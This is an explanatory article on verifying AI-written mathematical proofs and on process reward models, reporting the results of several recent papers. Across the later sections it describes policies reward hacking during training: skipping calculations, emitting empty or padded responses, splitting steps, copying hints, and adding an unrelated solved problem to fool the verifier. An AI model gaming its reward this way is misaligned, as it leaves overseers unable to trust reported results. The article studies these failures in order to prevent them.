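| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions | GPT-5.4 mini, 8 runs | Both methods found about 90% of wrong steps; modules gave 28% fewer false alarms per proof |
| Research papers that their authors later corrected | 100 papers, 109 known errors | GPT-5.4 mini, 8 runs | Both methods missed roughly 40% of known errors; modules missed fewer |
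| Proofs from First Proof, a set of research problems | 16 proofs, 24 errors | GPT-5.5, 1 run | Modules found 66% of errors, plain reading 54% |

On competition problems, the method's advantage was therefore mostly that it raised fewer false alarms. On research papers, it also found more errors but still missed many. For the First Proof set, 66% and 54% amount to about 16 and 13 of the 24 errors, a difference of only about three. Seven more runs raised the 66% only to 71% and left the 54% almost unchanged, because each run mostly missed the same errors as the one before.

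For Hard2Verify and the research papers, an error counted as found if the verifier reported the right location, whatever its objection was. Verifiers may therefore have understood fewer errors than were counted as found. Some of the false alarms on the research papers may be real errors that their authors never disclosed, so the true number of false alarms may also be lower.

When a model rewrites a proof, it may repair a flaw, and the checker then approves a proof that differs from the original. To reduce this risk, Barkallah and colleagues include an optional step in which a model compares the two versions and patches any differences. Results were worse without this step, but still better than with a plain reading of the proof.

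### Requiring a reason for every step

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) has the verifier expand each step instead of looking for a flaw in it. (This is not the Sun who led the work on variance in Monte Carlo labels.) For each step, an agent must write down what the step takes from the proof itself, what it takes from outside, and which trivial facts it uses. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise source, and its conditions must hold. The agent accepts a proof only if it can verify every step, and rejects it after five consecutive attempts without progress.

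Sun tested the agent on 21 model-written proofs, also from First Proof. Experts considered 11 of them valid and 10 flawed. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted, of 10 | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 | Correct, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, strict prompt | 2 | 3.67 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 | 18 |
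| Sun's agent | 0 | 3 | 18 |

(A rejection counted as correct only if the judge also located a genuine flaw, so the first column may include some proofs that a judge rejected for the wrong reason.)

All three simpler judges repeatedly accepted one flawed proof that Aletheia, a Google research agent, wrote for the seventh problem. Sun attributes such mistakes to proofs that present false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous style. A judge can't easily detect that a proof misstates an unfamiliar theorem, but requiring a source can reveal that the theorem doesn't exist as stated.

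The agent accepted none of the ten flawed proofs, but ten are too few to show that it rarely would. An agent that accepts 26% of flawed proofs would still have a 5% chance of accepting none of ten independent ones. The agent also judged no more proofs correctly than the sentence-by-sentence judge, because it rejected one more valid proof. Two of its three false rejections involved a matrix whose stated definition allowed zeros on the diagonal, which would make a later division impossible. Experts in the field assume these entries are positive. Whether the agent was wrong or just strict in these two cases depends on how much a proof may leave unstated.

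Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model's training data included discussions of these public problems. That is plausible, but the test can't show whether the model succeeded because of leaked answers or better judgement, so it doesn't establish that the elaborate procedure is needed.

Some research teams use a generative verifier for the first screening and leave the decision to people. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* with 700 conjectures marked open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. After AI verification and then expert evaluation, they addressed 13 of them, five with seemingly new solutions and eight by finding earlier ones. This result is weak evidence of the verifier's accuracy, because most of the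 conjectures may have had no correct solution for it to accept. Calculating a false acceptance rate would require the number of wrong solutions the verifier saw and how many of those it accepted.

### What a formal checker settles

For some Erdős problems, a program has checked the whole proof. In a formal language such as Lean, every symbol has one meaning, and the checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so fluent writing and a familiar style have no effect. The checker can't accept an invalid step if it works correctly and the proof adds no extra assumptions.

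One such proof came in January 2026 from Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this Lean proof as the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem that had no known solution. A complete formal proof must also avoid "sorry", a Lean keyword that marks a claim as unproved. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the system LeanMarathon formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems without using "sorry".

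Formal checkers still cannot verify most proofs. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries lack much of the material that modern research needs, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years even with AI assistance. Generative verifiers will therefore keep judging proofs that have not been formalised.

A formal checker also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Lean's natural numbers include no negative ones, so it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. If someone translates the distance between two natural numbers a and b as a − b, the distance between 3 and 5 becomes 0, and a correct proof about this "distance" may not apply to the real one. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because a valid derivation can reach any conclusion from an impossible assumption such as 5 ≤ x ≤ −5.

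The checker also doesn't test whether a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems and Aristotle formalised them, but that some of the problems already had solutions in the literature. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

Someone has to read both the statement and the problem to decide whether they match. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so a person has far less to check. If a language model does the comparison instead, as in the extra check that Barkallah and colleagues added for the First Proof problems, false acceptance becomes possible again at that step.

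## What lowers the rate of false acceptance, and at what cost?

Formal checking keeps invalid steps out of formalised proofs, but few proofs are formalised. For other reasoning, engineers have to improve an imperfect verifier or limit the harm it does. Cleaner step labels and rubric rewards both help. Other remedies change how a PRM learns, how its scores become rewards, or how much evidence about correctness goes into training. Some of these lower the false acceptance rate, while others only reduce the reward a policy can gain from a wrongly accepted step.

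### Training on pairs of steps

An ordinary PRM learns from one step at a time. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* trains it on pairs instead, each made of a correct and a wrong next step after the same partial solution. If the PRM scores the correct step r⁺ and the wrong one r⁻, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The contrastive loss depends only on the gap between the correct step's score and the wrong step's. Suppose these scores are 0.85 and 0.80. The ordinary loss pushes the 0.80 hard towards 0, even if the two steps share most of their reasoning and differ only in a final arithmetic slip. The contrastive loss only widens the gap, and it would treat scores of 0.45 and 0.40 the same way. Because it doesn't set the overall level of the scores, engineers should choose the threshold again after training.

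The labels in PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. The researchers raised the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and using them as wrong next steps. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the line that states the root is true, but it is out of place straight after the first line. These negatives need no new human labels, and they are hard to recognise because they are relevant to the problem and often correct in themselves.

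Training began with the pairs that the PRM already separated by a wide gap and moved to narrower ones. The researchers dropped every pair in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher, because such pairs are hard to learn from reliably. Their main run also left out pairs with gaps below 0.1, leaving about 132,000 pairs. This filtering probably made training more stable, but the discarded pairs include the PRM's worst false acceptances.

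The table separates the effects of the loss and the added pairs on PRMBench, again for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.6% |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 pairs from existing labels | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Contrastive loss, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

False acceptance fell sharply only when the new loss and the later-step negatives were used together. The PRM's score for circular reasoning rose by 11 points, from 55.0 to 66.0, more than for any other type of error, while its score for confidently stated falsehoods fell from 78.5 to 75.6. Later-step negatives are steps that come too early in a solution, so they teach a PRM to notice steps that are out of order. Much of the improvement may therefore be in detecting misplaced steps rather than false ones.

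The extra false rejections add up over a long solution. If the verifier's mistakes on different steps were independent, the chance of passing every check would fall from 62% to 26% for a sound ten-step solution, and from 45% to 14% for one with a single wrong step. A system that requires every step to pass would therefore need more than twice as many samples to find a sound solution it accepts.

The researchers also used both versions of the PRM as the reward for training a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

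| Benchmark | Original PRM | Contrastive PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Minerva Math | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |

Only the gain on GSM8K is both large and measured on many problems. The AMC percentages are consistent with 3 and 8 correct answers out of 83, and the loss on Minerva Math is a single problem. The results suggest that the contrastive PRM is the better reward, at least on easy problems. But the paper gives no scores for the policy before training, so the results don't show that training with either PRM improved the policy.

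### Counting the worst step

A policy can exploit a PRM partly because of how reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Normally, the credit for a step is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. This favours a long solution with one bad step over a shorter sound one:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, the third wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.80 | 0.10 |
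| Three sound steps | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 2.55 | 0.85 |

In this example the PRM gave the flawed step a low score, but adding the scores together hid the error. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replace the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. To implement this, they weight the scores so that low ones dominate, then add the weighted scores. With their settings, the four scores in the first row become roughly 0.0003, 0.0003, 0.1 and 0.0003.

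In one experiment, a PRM trained on PRM800K supplied the rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems. When the rewards for each reasoning step were summed, training collapsed at training step 25. The PRM gave good scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem and negative scores to wrong calculations, so the policy learned to write the remarks and skip the calculations. By training step 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

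With the minimum, the average rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% that the same policy reached when trained only on final answers. The policy trained with the minimum also reached the same MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. But these scores come from the best saved version of each model, and identifying that version requires known answers. This matters because the policy trained on PRM scores alone still learned to exploit them at around step 270, when it began to give empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it did not penalize these responses for lacking a solution.

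Cheng and colleagues then supplied known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems and rewarded right answers on those. Training stayed stable, and the average rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of this gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The two other policies they trained improved more evenly, each gaining about 2.5 points on those four, so the known answers probably helped.

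However, a small share of known answers doesn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in training Qwen2.5-7B, the policy collapsed within five updates. The policy had started writing long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, and the PRM didn't penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

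PURE doesn't make a PRM accept fewer wrong steps. If the PRM had scored the third step above at 0.9 instead of 0.1, the minimum would have been 0.9 and the flawed solution would have scored higher than the sound one. As in best-of-n selection, taking the minimum also means that one mistakenly low step score gives a sound solution a low score overall.

### Linking the steps to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what the score means. (This is a different team from the one that developed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.) Their model estimates h(t), the chance that step t is the first from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The chance that a solution of T steps stays on course throughout is then

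S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to log S(T), where S(T) is the estimated chance of success. If a four-step solution has h values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.02, the rewards are −0.02, −0.02, −0.92 and −0.02, and S(T) is 38%.

No reward can be positive, so extra steps never raise the total. With an ordinary PRM, the policy raised its reward by writing long, repetitive text while its accuracy fell. The policy trained on the conditional scores didn't do this. In principle it could still have learned to write almost nothing, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, because a response without a wrong step avoids nearly all the penalties.

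Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks when trained without known answers, compared with 36.9% for an ordinary PRM, 42.2% for PURE and 43.7% for training on final answers alone. The two AIME benchmarks, which have 30 problems each, contribute a lot to these gaps. On the other four, the lead over training on final answers is about two points, compared with about five across all six.

The method needs some labels showing where errors occur. Without them, best-of-n accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.0% with 8 samples to 38.2% with 128. With labels for a tenth of the flawed solutions, accuracy with 128 samples was 47.6%, and with labels for all of them it was 56.6%.

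The conditional model doesn't solve the problem of right answers with flawed reasoning. Its training assumes that no step went wrong if the final answer is right, so, like a value model, it learns to approve crossing out the sixes in 16/64. The tests measured only final answers, so they don't show whether the model accepts fewer invalid steps than an ordinary PRM.

### Keeping step rewards from outweighing the outcome

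When final answers can be checked, engineers often add PRM scores to the reward from that check so that the policy gets feedback on every step. A wrong answer with many approved steps can then receive a higher total reward than a right one. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) offers two ways to prevent this. The simpler one subtracts a solution's average step reward from each of its steps. For example, step rewards of 1, 1, −1 and 1 average 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The adjusted step rewards of every solution add up to zero, so the total reward depends only on the final answer, and the policy that is best under the answer check remains the best.

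Forbes and colleagues checked the method on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions in a range of subjects. With the original step rewards, 3.2% of the solutions had a wrong answer but the highest total reward for their question. Both corrections reduced this to zero, whereas with an earlier correction called Delta the figure was 13.5%. They trained no policy, so it is unclear how much the adjusted step rewards speed up learning.

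They also count it as a failure when a right answer earns less than the top reward for its question, which was true of 44.8% of the solutions. Some of these may have been right answers with worse reasoning, which a good PRM should indeed rank lower. The guarantee rules this out. Consider two solutions for 16/64:

| Solution | Step rewards | After subtracting the average | Answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
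| Divides both numbers by 16, writes 1/4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Crosses out the sixes, writes 1/4 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both solutions earn the same total reward, even though the PRM rejected the invalid step. The guarantee prevents the PRM's mistakes from overriding the answer check, but it also prevents the PRM from correcting the answer check's mistakes. If the answer check accepts flawed reasoning, a policy that always reasons badly but answers correctly is still among those with the highest reward.

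### What the training record can't reveal

One might hope to find such solutions by monitoring the training itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this can't work in general. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as answer checks and unit tests.)

Their argument can be illustrated with two solutions, A and B, that the verifier accepts. Whether A is correct and B is wrong or the reverse, the rewards, the updates and the policy's behaviour are identical. A method that uses only this record can't distinguish the two cases, so if it suppresses B when B is wrong, it also suppresses B when B is correct. More logging doesn't help, because any further measurements would also be the same in both cases.

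The proof allows any assignment of correctness that fits the verifier's verdicts, however implausible. A person who understands fractions can see which way of reducing 16/64 is valid, but that knowledge comes from outside the training record. The result therefore shows that reliably reducing accepted errors requires outside information, not that the errors are impossible to detect.

Moya and colleagues use audits to find out whether accepted responses are correct. Their correction changes the policy to make the errors found in audits less likely, and removes any part of that change that would alter the verifier's overall acceptance rate. The probability taken from accepted errors then goes to correct responses.

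Ordinary training continues at the same time and may be pushing towards errors, so the correction has to be stronger than that push. Let g be the direction in which training raises acceptance fastest, d the direction in which accepted errors become more likely fastest, and d⊥ the part of d at right angles to g. With a correction of strength λ, accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common if

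λ‖d⊥‖² > d · g

If d and g point the same way, d⊥ is zero and no correction is strong enough. This would happen if the policy couldn't become more acceptable to the verifier without also making more errors.

The theorem also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces. In practice, partial coverage can be enough if suppressing the audited errors also suppresses the others. The theorem further assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If it does, accepted errors and the total share of correct responses may both fall.

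To test the correction, Moya and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was right in those digits and wrong in the earlier ones, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

| Training | Correct responses on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | 2.2% |
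| With audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, so no one could have detected the failure from its own figures. The task suits the correction well, though, because all the errors came from one trick, and auditing a few of them taught the model to avoid the rest. Flawed mathematical reasoning takes many forms, and a model that learns not to cancel digits may still divide by zero. The test also used an outcome verifier rather than a PRM.

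The audits take the most work. A program can supply the correct output for this task, but judging a proof requires an expert. Hard2Verify's annotators needed about 16 minutes per step.

### Checking each step many times

A language model can make some of these judgements for less, but it makes errors of its own. In *ScalePRM*, Qwen3-32B judged every step of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, without seeing the correct answers, and the majority verdict became each step's label. For training, *ScalePRM* selected one of the 16 written evaluations whose verdicts matched the majority on every step. It then trained a 14-billion-parameter generative verifier to produce either such evaluations or only their verdicts.

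The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves to test the method. The majority labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. If each check had an independent 76% chance of being right, a majority vote of 16 checks would be right about 98% of the time. The checks must therefore share many mistakes, which more votes would not remove.

On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on verdicts alone had an average F1 of 67.5 with majority labels and 63.9 with labels from a single check. The gain was about the same when a 14-billion-parameter model did the checking, so it didn't depend on using a stronger model. But F1 alone doesn't show how much false acceptance fell.

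The checker scored 66.4 when given the right answer, slightly lower than with voting. The researchers explain that knowing the answer influences how the checker judges the steps. The checker tends to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and to reject sound ones when it is wrong. Known answers can therefore introduce the same bias as Monte Carlo labels, even when a model reads every step.

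The 16 checks require about a million examinations in total, but these are run only once, before training. The trained verifier then provided the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The resulting model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks when the verifier wrote out its reasoning and 44.1% when it gave only verdicts, compared with 43.9% for a reward based on known answers. The verifier that wrote out its reasoning was the better reward even though it had the lower ProcessBench score, 65.7.

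These results depended on closing several loopholes that the policy found during training:

| Reward | How the policy exploited it |
|---|---|
| The verifier's final verdict, with no rules on format | It added an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the verifier judged that one instead |
| A weighted sum of the verdict and the share of correct steps | It split simple operations into many small steps |
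| Step rewards divided by the number of steps | It put the whole solution into a single step |

The second trick, splitting a solution into more steps, raises the reward even when the verifier catches the error. The share of correct steps makes up 40% of that reward, so a solution with one wrong step out of four gets 0.30 for its steps. Split into twelve steps with one wrong, the same solution gets 0.37. The first trick produced perfect scores and almost no right answers until the researchers allowed only one final answer with nothing after it.

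One experiment also used voting directly as a reward, treating the most common of 16 answers as correct. This worked at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A majority vote is useful for labelling existing solutions, but a policy that trains on the vote can change the outcome.
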